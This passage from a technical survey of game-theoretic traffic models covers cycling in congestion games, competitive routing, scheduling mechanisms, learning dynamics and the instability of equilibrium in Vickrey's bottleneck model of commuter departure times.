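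The cycle depends on drivers disagreeing about how much an extra car slows a route. On route 1, a second car adds six minutes for driver 2 but only three for driver 3. *Congestion games with player-specific constants* shows that improving moves on parallel links cannot cycle if drivers differ only by a fixed amount per route, such as a toll that some mind more than others.

### When the only equilibrium is mixed

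Cycling can become inescapable if the players also add different amounts of traffic. Milchtaich gives an example with three drivers who add one, two and three units. Each driver has two usable routes, route 3 and one other. Driver 1 prefers route 3 exactly when driver 3 is not on it, driver 2 when driver 1 is not on it, and driver 3 when driver 2 is not on it. These preferences cannot all be satisfied at once, so some driver always wants to move and no pure equilibrium exists. From any starting state, best replies soon enter a cycle of six states. Only one driver wants to move in each of these states, so the cycle continues even if the drivers move in random order.

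This game does have a unique equilibrium. Solving for it from the payoffs gives a mixed equilibrium in which the drivers take route 3 with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.67 and 0.70. It is also unstable if the drivers adjust their probabilities gradually, as in continuous-time replicator dynamics. A driver's gain from switching depends on the other drivers' probabilities but not on the driver's own, so every diagonal entry of the matrix of slopes at the equilibrium is zero, and so is the trace. The determinant is negative, which for three players agrees with the index of +1 that a unique equilibrium must have. The three growth rates therefore add up to zero and have a negative product, so one is negative and the other two have positive real parts, and small perturbations grow.

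Adjustment can go on forever with only two players if one of them prefers to share a resource. In *Games with Congestion-Averse and Congestion-Seeking Players*, Milchtaich and Zalkind describe a player who avoids crowds and another who seeks them, choosing between two identical resources. The first keeps moving away and the second keeps following. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses between the resources at random with equal probability.

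### Players who split their traffic

A trucking firm can split its fleet among several roads, and a network operator can split its data among several links. Such a player takes into account the delay that each part of its traffic causes the rest.

Suppose the thirty vehicles belong to several firms, each of which minimizes the total travel time of its own fleet, and treat the fleets as divisible. If firm i has yᵢ vehicles on the direct road and the total there is y, moving slightly more of its fleet to that road costs it 45 + y + yᵢ minutes per vehicle. The term yᵢ is the delay to its own vehicles. The firm is content when this equals the 50 minutes of the bypass, so its best reply is

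yᵢ = (5 − vehicles of the other firms on the direct road) / 2.

In the only equilibrium with I identical firms, each firm sends 5/(I + 1) vehicles down the direct road. A single firm sends 2.5, the number that minimizes total travel time. Two firms together send 3.3, and as the number of firms grows, the total approaches the user equilibrium of five.

In *Competitive Routing in Multiuser Communication Networks*, Orda, Rom and Shimkin (1993) proved that the equilibrium is unique for any number of users on any number of parallel links. They assume that a user's marginal cost, the cost of sending slightly more over a link, rises strictly with both the user's own flow and the total flow on that link.

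The proof is by contradiction. If there are two equilibria, X and Y, some links may carry more total flow in Y than in X. A user whose marginal cost is no higher in Y sends no more over these links than in X, because their total flow is higher. A user whose marginal cost is higher in Y sends at least as much as in X over all the other links, where the total is no higher. Since each user's demand is fixed, this user also sends no more over the first set of links. No user therefore sends more over those links in Y, which contradicts their higher total flow. Once the totals agree, a similar comparison shows that each user's flows agree too.

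This reasoning does not extend to all networks. Orda and colleagues constructed a network with four nodes and two users, each sending 40 units between the same two nodes, that has two equilibria. On one link, the users send 22 and 18 units in one equilibrium and 20 and 23 in the other. Their uniqueness result holds on any network if all users have the same origin, destination, demand and cost functions. *Topological Uniqueness of the Nash Equilibrium for Selfish Routing* (Richman and Shimkin, 2007) extends the result to the nearly parallel networks that also appear in Milchtaich's theorem about nonatomic users. *Competitive Routing in Networks With Polynomial Costs*, by Altman, Başar and colleagues, proves uniqueness on general networks for a class of polynomial delays that road planners use.

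### Do firms that split their traffic reach the equilibrium?

The convergence proof by Orda and colleagues covers only two users who share two links and take turns choosing their best replies. If one user puts more on a link, the other's best reply is to put no more there than before. Each user's flow on a link therefore moves in one direction only, and it converges because it is bounded. In the example with two firms, both start with every vehicle on the bypass. The first firm sends 2.5 vehicles by the direct road, then 1.88, then 1.72. The second sends 1.25, then 1.56, then 1.64. Both approach 5/3. Orda and colleagues warn that the proof does not readily extend to more users or links.

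If the firms reply simultaneously, three are enough to prevent convergence. Suppose all three keep off the direct road. Each then sends 2.5 vehicles there, for a total of 7.5 and a travel time of 52.5 minutes. Each firm's rivals now have five vehicles on the road, so its best reply is zero, and the cycle starts again. In the unique equilibrium, each firm sends 1.25 vehicles. If all firms deviate from equilibrium by the same amount, the deviation stays the same size with three firms and grows with four or more.

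When the firms take turns adjusting, any number of them converge to the equilibrium, because delay on the direct road rises linearly with traffic. Linear delay makes the firms' marginal costs the partial derivatives of a single convex function, and each best reply lowers that function. Such a function generally doesn't exist when delay is nonlinear.

A condition that J. B. Rosen published in 1965 covers some of these cases. Let f and f′ be two patterns of flow, and let Kᵢ be the list of user i's marginal costs on the links. Rosen's condition, diagonal strict convexity, requires positive weights pᵢ such that

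Σᵢ pᵢ (fᵢ − f′ᵢ) · (Kᵢ(f) − Kᵢ(f′)) > 0

whenever f and f′ differ. This is strict monotonicity, applied to marginal costs instead of travel times, and it implies a unique equilibrium by the same two-line proof.

Rosen's condition also implies that gradient play converges in continuous time. In gradient play, each user steadily shifts flow in the direction that lowers its own cost fastest, at a speed proportional to pᵢ. The Lyapunov function is half the squared distance to the equilibrium f\*. This function changes at a rate of at most −Σᵢ pᵢ (fᵢ − f\*ᵢ) · Kᵢ(f). No user gains by shifting flow at f\*, so the sum is at least zero when Kᵢ(f\*) replaces Kᵢ(f). By Rosen's condition, the sum with Kᵢ(f) is then positive whenever f ≠ f\*, so the distance shrinks.

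The thirty-vehicle game satisfies the condition for any number of firms, so the three firms cycle only because their steps are too large. If each of I firms changes its flow every day by η times the difference in marginal cost, they converge when η(I + 1) is below 2. Simultaneous best replies follow the same rule with η = ½, which is too large for three or more firms.

Orda and colleagues show that Rosen's condition is demanding. For links with the delay 1/(capacity − flow), a standard model of queues in data networks, the condition holds for two users if each link could carry all their traffic alone, but it may fail when traffic is near capacity. For delays proportional to a power of the flow, it holds for two users up to the seventh power. Extending their calculation to I users gives a limit of 3 + 4/(I − 1), so with fourth-power delays the condition holds for at most five users. If the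 condition fails, that does not prove the equilibrium is unstable.

Splitting is not always practical, because packets that travel by different paths can arrive out of order. Orda and colleagues expected that users restricted to one path might have no equilibrium and might oscillate. Harks and Klimm (2010), in *Congestion Games with Variable Demands*, studied users who pick one path and also decide how much to send. They proved that a class of cost functions guarantees a pure equilibrium only if all its members are straight lines or all are exponentials with the same growth rate. Of these, only straight lines guarantee that a sequence of improving moves ends. Neither result implies that the equilibrium is unique, since two identical users on separate identical links can swap places.

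### The order in which a machine runs its jobs

In a scheduling game, each job's owner picks a machine and wants the job to finish as early as possible. A job may take longer on some machines than on others. Its finishing time also depends on which jobs the machine runs before it, so the rule for ordering jobs is part of the game. Changing this rule changes the equilibria and how owners respond to one another, even if the jobs and machines stay the same.

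In *(Almost) Optimal Coordination Mechanisms for Unrelated Machine Scheduling*, Azar, Jain and Mirrokni proposed that each machine run its jobs in order of inefficiency, which is a job's time on that machine divided by its time on its fastest machine. With m machines, the last job in any pure equilibrium then finishes within 2 log₂ m + 4 times the best possible time. If every machine instead runs its shortest job first, the ratio can be as high as m/2.

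But the inefficiency rule may leave the owners with no pure equilibrium. In the example of Azar and colleagues, job A can run only on machine 1 and takes 20 units of time. Another job keeps machine 4 busy for 50 units, so nobody else goes there. The other three jobs take these times:

| Job | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Machine 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2 | 12 | cannot run | 1.98 |
| C | 4 | 24 | 25 | 3.95 |
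| D | 5 | 28 | cannot run | 4.9 |

Machine 1 runs the jobs in the order A, B, C, D. Machine 2 runs D before B, because D takes 5.7 times as long there as on its fastest machine and B takes 6.1 times as long. The owners' best replies can then form a cycle of six moves. The table gives the finishing times before each move.

| Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20, B 22, D 27 | empty | C 25 | B to machine 2, to finish at 12 |
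| A 20, D 25 | B 12 | C 25 | C to machine 1, to finish at 24 |
| A 20, C 24, D 29 | B 12 | empty | D to machine 2, to finish at 28 |
| A 20, C 24 | D 28, B 40 | empty | B to machine 1, to finish at 22 |
| A 20, B 22, C 26 | D 28 | empty | C to machine 3, to finish at 25 |
| A 20, B 22 | D 28 | C 25 | D to machine 1, to finish at 27 |

This game, unlike Milchtaich's table, has no pure equilibrium, so changing the order of moves cannot bring the players to rest. It has exactly one mixed equilibrium, in which B chooses evenly between machines 1 and 2, C chooses evenly between machines 1 and 3, and D picks machine 2 with probability 5/14. The trace argument for the three drivers also applies here, so this equilibrium repels under replicator dynamics.

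If the machines ran the shortest job first, the same owners would settle. B would finish at 1.98 on machine 4, and no other job could delay B or finish earlier on any machine. With B in place, C would finish at 4 on machine 1, and no other job could delay it. D would then run after B on machine 4. In general, each round of best replies permanently fixes at least one more job's machine, so n jobs settle within n rounds. Without ties, the equilibrium is unique.

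Azar and colleagues combine this property with the idea behind the inefficiency rule. In their policy Split & Shortest, each machine divides its time equally among about log₂ m virtual machines. Each virtual machine takes the jobs whose inefficiency lies in a certain range and runs the shortest first. Best replies converge within n rounds, and the last job finishes within a constant multiple of (log m)² times the best possible time, compared with log m for the inefficiency rule. The designer therefore gives up some efficiency at equilibrium so that the owners' best replies reach one. *An almost ideal coordination mechanism* (2016) reduces this loss with the policy DCOORD, which produces a potential game in which even the worst equilibrium is within a constant multiple of log m times the optimum.

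Azar and colleagues also show that a game with three jobs and two machines may have no pure equilibrium. In their example, machine 1 runs the jobs in the order A, B, C and machine 2 in the order C, A, B. Given the jobs' processing times, A wants to avoid C's machine, B wants to avoid A's, and C wants to avoid B's. This is the same cycle as with the three drivers, and again the only equilibrium is mixed. If both machines used the same order, the first job could ignore the others, the second would need to consider only the first, and the jobs' choices would settle.

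### Drivers who know only their own travel times

To choose a best reply, players must know how the options they did not choose would have turned out, but most commuters know only how long their own trip took. *A payoff-based learning procedure and its application to traffic games* (Cominetti, Melo and Sorin, 2010) models N such drivers on parallel routes. Each driver i keeps an estimate xᵢᵣ of the travel time on each route r and picks route r with the logit probability πᵢᵣ, proportional to exp(−βᵢ xᵢᵣ), where βᵢ is the inverse of the noise level. After the trip, the driver replaces the estimate for the route taken with a weighted average of the old estimate and the new travel time, and leaves the other estimates unchanged. The weight on the new travel time shrinks over time, for example as 1/n on day n.

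The theory of random processes with shrinking steps connects this daily learning to a smooth mean equation:

dxᵢᵣ/dt = πᵢᵣ (Cᵢᵣ − xᵢᵣ).

Cᵢᵣ is driver i's expected travel time on route r, given the other drivers' probabilities. The factor πᵢᵣ appears because the driver learns about a route only when using it. At a rest point, every estimate is correct on average. If one rest point attracts every path of the mean equation, the daily process converges to it with probability one.

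Cominetti and colleagues prove that such a point exists if

(sum of the other drivers' β) × δ < 2

for every driver, where δ is the largest increase in travel time that one more driver can cause on any route. If all the estimates change by at most ε, each driver's probability of taking a route changes by at most βε/2, and each such change alters anybody's expected time by at most δ times as much. Adding up the other drivers gives a total change of less than ε, so the differences between estimates shrink.

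This condition tightens as the number of drivers grows. With the thirty cars, δ is one minute, so β must be below 2/29, or about 0.07. A one-minute gap then changes the odds of choosing a route by about 7% at most. Drivers this insensitive converge to a rest point far from the user equilibrium. At the limit of the condition, that rest point has about 11 cars on the direct road on average.

For identical drivers, Cominetti and colleagues prove that the rest point is unique as long as βδ is below 2, whatever the number of drivers. In the thirty-car example, this allows a value of β 29 times as large, and near the top of the range about five cars take the direct road. But in this wider range they prove only that the rest point attracts nearby states. Their simulations also converged from other states, but the potential function did not always decrease along the way, so they could not use it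 to prove convergence.

Dumett and Cominetti (2018), in *On the stability of an adaptive learning dynamics in traffic games*, asked what happens at larger values of β. For two drivers and two routes they have a complete answer. Let π₁ and π₂ be the drivers' probabilities of taking one particular route, and let D be the sum, over both routes, of the extra time that a second driver adds. A rest point is stable if

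β₁β₂D² × π₁(1 − π₁) × π₂(1 − π₂) < 1.

The game has one, two or three rest points. A lone rest point is stable except at a borderline value of the parameters. If there are three, the middle one repels and the other two attract. Solutions of the mean equation converge to a rest point from almost every starting point.

The two identical links from the start of this section have D = 2. When β is below 2, the only rest point has both drivers choosing a link by coin toss, and it is stable. When β is above 2, this rest point is unstable and others exist. At β = 3, there are two stable states, in which one driver takes link 1 about 93% of the time and the other takes link 2 equally often. If driver 1 begins to favour link 1, driver 2 meets more traffic there and shifts to link 2, which makes link 1 even better for driver 1. The deviation therefore grows until the drivers mostly use different links.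 In a ring of three players who each avoid the one before, a deviation returns reversed to the player who started it, and the players cycle.

For more drivers and routes, Dumett and Cominetti have no proof, but the mean equation still converged in all their simulations. With identical drivers and a large β, the drivers split into groups whose members had the same estimates, and the group sizes were the same in every equilibrium that Dumett and Cominetti found.

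## Choosing when to travel: Vickrey's bottleneck model

Commuters choose when to leave home as well as which road to take, and the queue they meet depends on how many others left before them. The economist William Vickrey modelled this choice in 1969. According to Small's *The Bottleneck Model*, Richard Arnott, André de Palma and Robin Lindsey did much to elaborate the model, and it has been used in practical network planning. A 2020 review counted 232 journal articles that relied on Vickrey's work. Bar-Gera and colleagues note that only two of the studies it lists focus on how commuters adjust from day to day.

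### One bridge and three costs

N identical commuters drive to work each morning over a bridge that lets through at most s cars an hour. If cars arrive faster than that, they queue and cross in order of arrival. The rest of the drive takes the same time for everyone, so the model sets it to zero. Commuters therefore join the queue the moment they leave home and reach work the moment they leave the queue. They all want to arrive at the same time, and each pays

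cost = waiting time + β × time early + γ × time late.

The model measures costs in minutes of waiting. It requires β to be below 1, which means commuters would rather arrive at work a minute early than spend that minute in the queue.

Suppose 6,000 commuters all want to arrive at 9:00 and must cross a bridge that carries 50 cars a minute, so getting everyone across takes two hours. Let β be 0.5 and γ be 2.

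### The equilibrium queue

In a user equilibrium, nobody can lower their cost by leaving at another time, so the bridge is in constant use from the first crossing to the last. If it stood idle at some moment before 9:00, the first commuter could cross then instead, still without waiting, and be less early. If it stood idle after 9:00, the last commuter could do the same and be less late.

The first commuter has nobody ahead and does not wait. The last commuter does not wait either, because anyone at the back of a queue could leave home later and still reach work at the same time. Both therefore pay only for being early or late, and they must pay the same. If the first is e hours early and the last is l hours late, then

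βe = γl and e + l = N/s,

and everybody's cost is

βγ/(β + γ) × N/s.

In the example, each commuter's total cost is equivalent to 48 minutes of waiting. The first commuter crosses at 7:24, 96 minutes early, and the last at 9:24, 24 minutes late. Everyone in between waits long enough to make up the difference between 48 minutes and their cost of being early or late.

This determines how fast people leave home. Of two early commuters who reach work a minute apart, the later one saves β minutes of schedule cost and so must wait β minutes longer. They therefore leave home only 1 − β minutes apart, and the departure rate is s/(1 − β), or 100 cars a minute. The same reasoning gives a rate of s/(1 + γ), or about 17 cars a minute, for late commuters. The rate drops at 8:12, when the commuter who will arrive at exactly 9:00 leaves home.

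| Leaves home | Waits (minutes) | Reaches work | Cost of being early or late (minutes) | Total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:24 | 0 | 7:24 | 48 | 48 |
| 7:48 | 24 | 8:12 | 24 | 48 |
| 8:12 | 48 | 9:00 | 0 | 48 |
| 8:48 | 24 | 9:12 | 24 | 48 |
| 9:24 | 0 | 9:24 | 48 | 48 |

Commuters wait 24 minutes on average, and all of that time is wasted. If they left home at a steady 50 cars a minute from 7:24, everyone could reach work at the same times as before without a queue. But the person who crossed at 9:00 would then arrive on time without waiting, and everyone else would want to cross at that time too.

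### What is unique

The derivation uniquely determines the cost, the start and end of the rush, the queue length and the departure rates. Smith proved in 1984 that an equilibrium exists for a broader class of schedule costs, and Carlos Daganzo proved in 1985 that it is unique.

The equilibrium does not determine who leaves when. A commuter who leaves at 7:30 one day and 8:40 the next has a trip cost of 48 minutes both times, and any two commuters can swap departure times without affecting anybody. Most adjustment rules for this model track the departure rate at each time of day rather than individual commuters, so under them a swap does not disturb the equilibrium. The indifference still matters for stability, because a commuter who moves to another time within the rush loses nothing by it. Only the effect of such moves on the queue could bring the rates back to equilibrium.

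When traffic is modelled as individual cars, the game may have no pure equilibrium. *Stability analysis of a departure time choice problem with atomic vehicle models* (Satsukawa, Wada and Iryo, 2024) instead uses an approximate equilibrium, in which no driver can gain more than a small amount by changing departure time. That amount shrinks to zero as the cars become smaller relative to the traffic.

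### Why the route-choice proofs fail

The convergence proofs for route choice require a potential or monotone costs. The bridge game has no potential, because a commuter who leaves at 7:40 delays one who leaves at 8:30, but not the reverse.

Costs are not monotone either. Suppose that 50 commuters who would have left between 8:30 and 8:35 leave between 7:40 and 7:45 instead. Fifty cars take up one minute of the bridge's capacity, so the 3,000 commuters who leave between 7:45 and 8:30 each wait a minute longer. The wait does not change for anyone who leaves after 8:35.

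An extra minute in the queue costs an early commuter only half a minute, because it also makes them a minute less early. It costs a late commuter three minutes, one for the wait and two for the lateness. During the five minutes that the 50 commuters joined, the extra delay builds up from zero to one minute. It averages half a minute and adds 0.25 minutes to the cost. During the five minutes they left, it falls from one minute to zero. The average is again half a minute, but these commuters are late, so it adds 1.5 minutes. The sum in the definition of monotone costs is

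50 × 0.25 − 50 × 1.5 = −62.5.

The sum is negative, so costs are not monotone. The time the 50 commuters left is now worse than the one they moved to, so those who still travel at the old time have a reason to follow. The same thing happened in the three-slot version of this model when the spillover ratio was above 2.

If both times had been early, the two terms would have cancelled, as they do in Mounce's model. But the jump in the cost of delay at 9:00 makes the sum negative.

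Satsukawa and colleagues describe how such a move spreads. The overtaken commuters now have costs above the equilibrium cost, so they look for better times, and some overtake others in turn. The researchers also point out that under the usual adjustment rules, nothing moves the first departure toward its equilibrium time, 7:24 in the example.

### The value of time at the destination

In *Monotonicity in the trip scheduling problem*, Lamotte and Geroliminis (2021) give an exact condition for monotone costs. They describe a commuter's preferences by the marginal utility of time, the value of one more minute in a place at a given time of day. In the example, a minute at home is always worth 1, a minute at work is worth 0.5 before 9:00 and 3 after it, and a minute in the queue is worth nothing. A longer queue takes time away from work, so an extra minute of delay costs whatever a minute at work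 is worth on arrival. The value of time at home does not affect this cost, because a longer queue does not change when the commuter left.

They prove that, for a bottleneck of constant capacity, costs are monotone if and only if the marginal utility of time at the destination never rises as the day goes on.

Lamotte and Geroliminis (2018), in *A quantitative analysis of (in)stability in the morning commute problem*, derived this condition from Mounce's result by measuring time on a clock that runs at speed w, the marginal utility of time at work. On this clock every unit of delay is equally bad, as it is for drivers who care only about travel time, and the bridge lets through s/w cars per unit of time. Mounce's condition that capacity never falls therefore becomes the condition that w never rises. In the example, the bridge's capacity on this clock is 6,000 before 9:00 and 1,000 afterwards,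 so lateness affects monotonicity as much as closing five sixths of the bridge at 9:00 would.

In the morning, w normally rises, since being at work matters more once the working day has begun. Lamotte and Geroliminis cite a survey of commuters' preferences by Yin-Yen Tseng and Erik Verhoef (2008) in support of this. If evening commuters would like to leave the office at 5:00 but value an hour at home equally whenever it comes, then w is constant, costs are monotone, and equilibrium is stable in continuous time under Smith dynamics and several other rules. This difference depends more on the purpose of the trip than on the time of day. For a parent who has to reach a nursery by 6:00 in the evening, w rises as it does for morning commuters.

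Guo, Yang and Huang proved in *A Two-Stage Iteration Method for Solving the Departure Time Choice Problem* that travel costs in the morning commute do not satisfy even quasi-monotonicity, a weaker condition than monotonicity. Quasi-monotonicity requires that if moving from departure pattern X to pattern Y would raise total cost when each departure time's cost is held at its level in X, the move does not lower total cost when those costs are held at their levels in Y.

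None of this proves that the morning equilibrium is unstable, because traffic can converge even when costs are not monotone. Lamotte and Geroliminis say their theorem suggests, but does not prove, instability for many schedule preferences and adjustment rules. Existing proofs cover only particular adjustment rules.

### From simulations to proofs

In 2000, De Palma reported the earliest evidence, from numerical examples. He tried four rules that shift commuters toward lower-cost departure times, and traffic typically oscillated instead of approaching Vickrey's equilibrium. According to Bar-Gera and colleagues, the exception was a rule based on the logit formula, which converged to a stochastic user equilibrium when unobserved influences on the choice were large enough compared with the costs of queueing and of being early or late. They call this paradoxical, since traffic settles most easily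 when commuters care least about these costs.

In *An analysis of instability in a departure time choice problem* (2008), Iryo studied commuters who gradually move to departure times with lower travel costs, by a rule based on the work of Smith and Mounce. Iryo defined a measure of distance from equilibrium, approximated how it changes from day to day, and found that it need not fall to zero. A numerical test supported this result. In a simulation that Iryo presented in *Departure Time Choices in Traffic Congestion*, the queue was still changing shape between day 300 and day 340.

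Iryo attributed the failure to the schedule cost, which falls until the preferred arrival time and rises after it. The later condition on w is more precise. When time at home has a constant value, w rises whenever the schedule cost curves upward. Even a schedule cost that always increases would therefore make the costs non-monotone if it rose at an increasing rate.

Guo, Yang and Huang (2018), in *Are We Really Solving the Dynamic Traffic Equilibrium Problem*, gave a proof where earlier work had relied on approximation. They began with Smith's rule, known in transport research as the proportional swap system, and extended the analysis to four other adjustment rules: the network tâtonnement process, simplex gravity flow dynamics, the projected dynamical system and evolutionary traffic dynamics. Under all five, traffic cannot reach the equilibrium if there are enough commuters. Many algorithms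 for computing equilibria in larger networks adjust gradually in the same way, so the result also casts doubt on their output.

Doubling the number of commuters on the same bridge makes the equilibrium rush twice as long and everyone's cost twice as high, but its shape stays the same. Under Smith dynamics with continuous days and departure times, the doubling speeds up adjustment and cannot make a stable equilibrium unstable. The condition on the number of commuters therefore makes sense if some part of the model has a fixed size, such as the length of a departure slot or a daily step. Later papers disagree on which version the proof covers. Lamotte and Geroliminis (2018), in *(In)stability of departure time choice with the bottleneck model*, describe it as a result for discrete days, while Bar-Gera and colleagues describe it as a result for continuous days, illustrated by simulations with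 discrete ones.

Iryo (2019), in *Instability of departure time choice problem*, proved a stronger result for replicator dynamics. The equilibrium is not even Lyapunov stable, which means that some states that start near it do not stay near it. Since the equilibrium is unique, no stable equilibrium exists under this rule.

### Why small disturbances grow

The following calculation uses the worked example to show how replicator dynamics amplify a disturbance. It is separate from Iryo's proof. Let t be the time in hours since 7:24, r(t) the equilibrium departure rate per hour, and w(t) the cost of an extra minute of delay to someone who leaves at t. For the first 0.8 hours, r is 6,000 and w is 0.5. For the remaining 1.2 hours, r is 1,000 and w is 3, so r × w equals the capacity s, 3,000, in both periods.

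Suppose the departure rates change slightly, and let Y(t) be the number of cars that have left by time t minus the number at equilibrium. All 6,000 commuters still travel during the rush, so Y is zero at the start and end. A commuter who leaves at t waits Y(t)/s hours longer than at equilibrium and pays w(t)Y(t)/s more.

If m is the average extra cost, then under replicator dynamics the rate at time t changes each day by approximately

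r(t) × (m − w(t)Y(t)/s) = m r(t) − Y(t).

Some disturbances keep their shape while they grow or shrink at a rate λ. Since the disturbance to the departure rate is the slope Y′(t), they satisfy

λY′(t) = m r(t) − Y(t).

Solving this equation from Y = 0 at 7:24 and requiring Y = 0 again at 9:24 leaves a condition on z = 1/λ:

e²ᶻ + 5e⁰·⁸ᶻ = 6.

If a disturbance died out, its λ, and therefore its z, would have a negative real part. Both exponentials would then be smaller than 1 in absolute value, and the left side could not add up to 6. So no disturbance of this form dies out. Some circle the equilibrium at a constant size, and the others grow.

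For the fastest-growing disturbance, λ is about 0.15 ± 0.27i. If a departure time whose cost is six minutes below average gains 10% more commuters a day, this disturbance completes a cycle in about 23 days and grows about thirtyfold in that time. If commuters react more slowly, each cycle takes longer, but the disturbance still grows about thirtyfold per cycle.

Disturbances grow because the departure rate drops at 8:12. If the rate were constant throughout the rush, as it would be if w were constant, the condition would be e²ᶻ = 1. All its solutions are purely imaginary, so every disturbance would circle without growing or shrinking.

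### Unsettled traffic that stays near equilibrium

These theorems cover rules that let commuters move to any better departure time, however far it is from their usual one. Rules that limit commuters to neighbouring times can behave differently. The results also depend on how the model represents congestion. Lamotte and Geroliminis studied a city region in which all vehicles slow down together as more of them enter. Their partly numerical analysis suggests that the equilibrium is locally stable under many rules when congestion is light, and may become unstable when it is heavy.

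A forecaster also needs to know how far traffic strays from the equilibrium, because a small cycle around it might not matter. Lamotte and Geroliminis regard this as perhaps the most important practical question, and their simulations for *(In)stability of departure time choice with the bottleneck model* give an idea of the distance. The rush lasts two hours, as in the worked example, and β and γ have the same values, but the change at the preferred arrival time is gradual. Commuters can leave at any minute between 6:00 and 9:00 and adjust once a day by Smith's rule.

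When commuters were moderately sensitive to cost differences, traffic approached the equilibrium for about 20 days and then kept oscillating around it. About 2% of commuters changed their departure time on any given day. At the worst time to leave, a trip took about 26 minutes longer on a slow day (the ninth decile) than on a fast day (the first decile). With sensitivity doubled, 5% changed each day and the gap was 32 minutes. These swings shrink when people's preferred arrival times differ enough.

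The simulations do not isolate the cause of the oscillation. Lamotte and Geroliminis tracked Smith's Lyapunov function V and the two parts of its rate of change. The part that depends on monotonicity nearly always raised V, so monotonicity usually fails along these paths. The total rate of change was still negative most of the time, so V should have kept falling if commuters had adjusted continuously. It rose and fell because they adjusted in daily jumps. Overshooting like that in the two-route case therefore accounts for at least some of the swings, and smaller steps might reduce them. Lamotte and Geroliminis could not tell whether some oscillation would remain even with very small steps. They also argue that less sensitive commuters might never get near the equilibrium, because a change of season or road capacity would disturb them first.

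Even so, the equilibrium may be a usable approximation in some conditions. In *Scheduling trips through a bottleneck*, Lamotte and Geroliminis (2019) used simulations to study when it approximates traffic that keeps oscillating, and found that relying on it introduces some systematic biases.

Traffic that never settles can also be described by the range of states it visits. In *Impacts of within-day decision-making within a stochastic process traffic assignment model*, Iryo, Watling and Hazelton (2026) treat commuters' choices as random, so that in the long run each state of traffic has a fixed probability. These probabilities are unique under weak conditions, but they may be spread over many states. Iryo and colleagues therefore measure how wide the spread is and, separately, how much of the movement between states follows near-regular cycles instead of fluctuating at random.

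## Travellers with different time costs: the 2026 instability theorem

In the bridge example, commuters at equilibrium are indifferent among all times within the rush, which might be why the equilibrium is unstable. Real commuters differ, and measured traffic is fairly regular from day to day, so Bar-Gera and colleagues asked whether the equilibrium becomes stable when travellers have different time costs. They expected the differences to help, but proved that no adjustment rule in a broad class leads travellers back to equilibrium.

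### Why differences might help

Suppose one commuter minds being early more than another does. At equilibrium, that commuter arrives closer to 9:00, and each strictly prefers their own arrival time to the other's, so the order of arrival is also fixed. If a disturbance moves one of them out of place, that commuter has a reason to go back, whereas a commuter in a population of identical travellers has none.

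Simulations by Lamotte and Geroliminis support this hope. They reran the model from the previous section with ten groups of commuters who preferred different arrival times. When these times had a standard deviation of 24 minutes, the oscillations disappeared for as long as the simulation ran. After about four weeks, fewer than 1% of commuters changed their departure time each day, compared with 5% when all were identical. At the worst time to leave, the difference in travel time between a slow and a fast day fell from 32 minutes to four. But when the preferred times differed only slightly, the swings were as large as with identical commuters.

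Their explanation is that people with their own preferred times consider a narrower range of alternatives. Fewer of them switch, and a commuter who moves by a few minutes delays only those who travel between the old time and the new one. However, a simulation cannot show whether the last small disturbances die out or only become too small to notice, so a proof is needed.

### A model with one number per traveller

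Bar-Gera and colleagues keep Vickrey's single bottleneck and one preferred arrival time for everybody. They number the travellers from 0 to N and replace the common penalties β and γ with β(n) and γ(n) for traveller n.

The key assumption is that β(n) rises continuously with n while γ(n) falls, so the more a traveller minds being early, the less they mind being late. This is plausible if people differ mainly in how much they value time at home. Someone who values it highly loses a lot by leaving home too early, and gains more from the extra time there when late. As before, β is always below 1.

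In the worked example, 600 travellers pass a bottleneck with a capacity of 300 per unit of time. If that unit is an hour and everyone wants to arrive at 9:00, the rush lasts two hours. The penalty β rises in equal steps from 0.01 to 0.91, and γ falls from 3 to 1.2. At equilibrium the first traveller arrives at −1.58, or 7:25, which is 95 minutes early. The table shows six of the travellers, with waits and costs in minutes.

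| Traveller | β | γ | Arrives | Waits | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 3.00 | 7:25 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 150 | 0.24 | 2.55 | 7:55 | 3.7 | 18.9 |
| 300 | 0.46 | 2.10 | 8:25 | 14.1 | 30.2 |
| 450 | 0.69 | 1.65 | 8:55 | 31.3 | 34.7 |
| 540 | 0.82 | 1.38 | 9:13 | 15.5 | 33.5 |
| 600 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 9:25 | 0 | 30.1 |

Each of them would be worse off at any other time. For traveller 300, arriving half an hour earlier would be 3.4 minutes worse. The preference is weak near the chosen time, where a shift of ten minutes makes a difference of less than half a minute.

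### Why there is only one equilibrium

The uniqueness proof begins with the order of arrival. If two arrival times t₁ < t₂ are both before 9:00, traveller n's schedule cost is higher at t₁ than at t₂ by β(n)(t₂ − t₁), which rises with n. If both are after 9:00, the difference is −γ(n)(t₂ − t₁), which also rises with n because γ falls. The difference rises with n as well when 9:00 lies between the two times. Travellers with higher numbers are therefore always more inclined toward the later time.

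Now suppose that at equilibrium traveller j arrives at t₁ and traveller k at t₂. Since j does not want to move to t₂, the wait must grow between the two times by at least j's difference in schedule cost. Since k does not want to move to t₁, the wait must grow by no more than k's difference. So k has the larger difference and therefore the higher number, which means that everybody arrives in numerical order.

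The rest of the proof determines the queue. As in Vickrey's model, the rush has no gaps, so it lasts exactly N/s. Traveller n is content with an early arrival time only if the wait is growing at the rate β(n) at that moment, and with a late one only if it is shrinking at the rate γ(n). The wait must also return to zero with the last arrival. Starting the rush earlier turns some late travellers into early ones, so the wait grows for longer and shrinks for less time. Exactly one starting time, 7:25 in the example, therefore makes the final wait zero.

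Akamatsu, Wada and colleagues (2021), in *A new look at departure time choice equilibrium models with heterogeneous users*, trace sorting of this kind to the Monge property, a condition on how the schedule costs of different travellers compare at earlier and later times. This one property explains both why commuters with different working hours arrive in the order in which they start work, and why commuters with different penalties arrive in the order of those penalties. If people differ in both penalties independently, they sort only within the early arrivals and within the late ones.

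Akamatsu and colleagues also show that the equilibrium solves a linear programming problem, assigning travellers to arrival times so that the total schedule cost is as low as the bottleneck's capacity allows. The equilibrium wait at each time acts as the price of arriving then.

A minimization like this does not give the departure-time game a potential function, because total schedule cost does not depend on how long travellers wait. If they arrive in the right order between 7:25 and 9:25, total schedule cost is at its minimum however long the waits are. The theorem concerns these states, in which only the waits can be out of equilibrium.

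### Rules that respond to local pressure

The theorem covers adjustment rules that satisfy three conditions, which Bar-Gera and colleagues build up one at a time.

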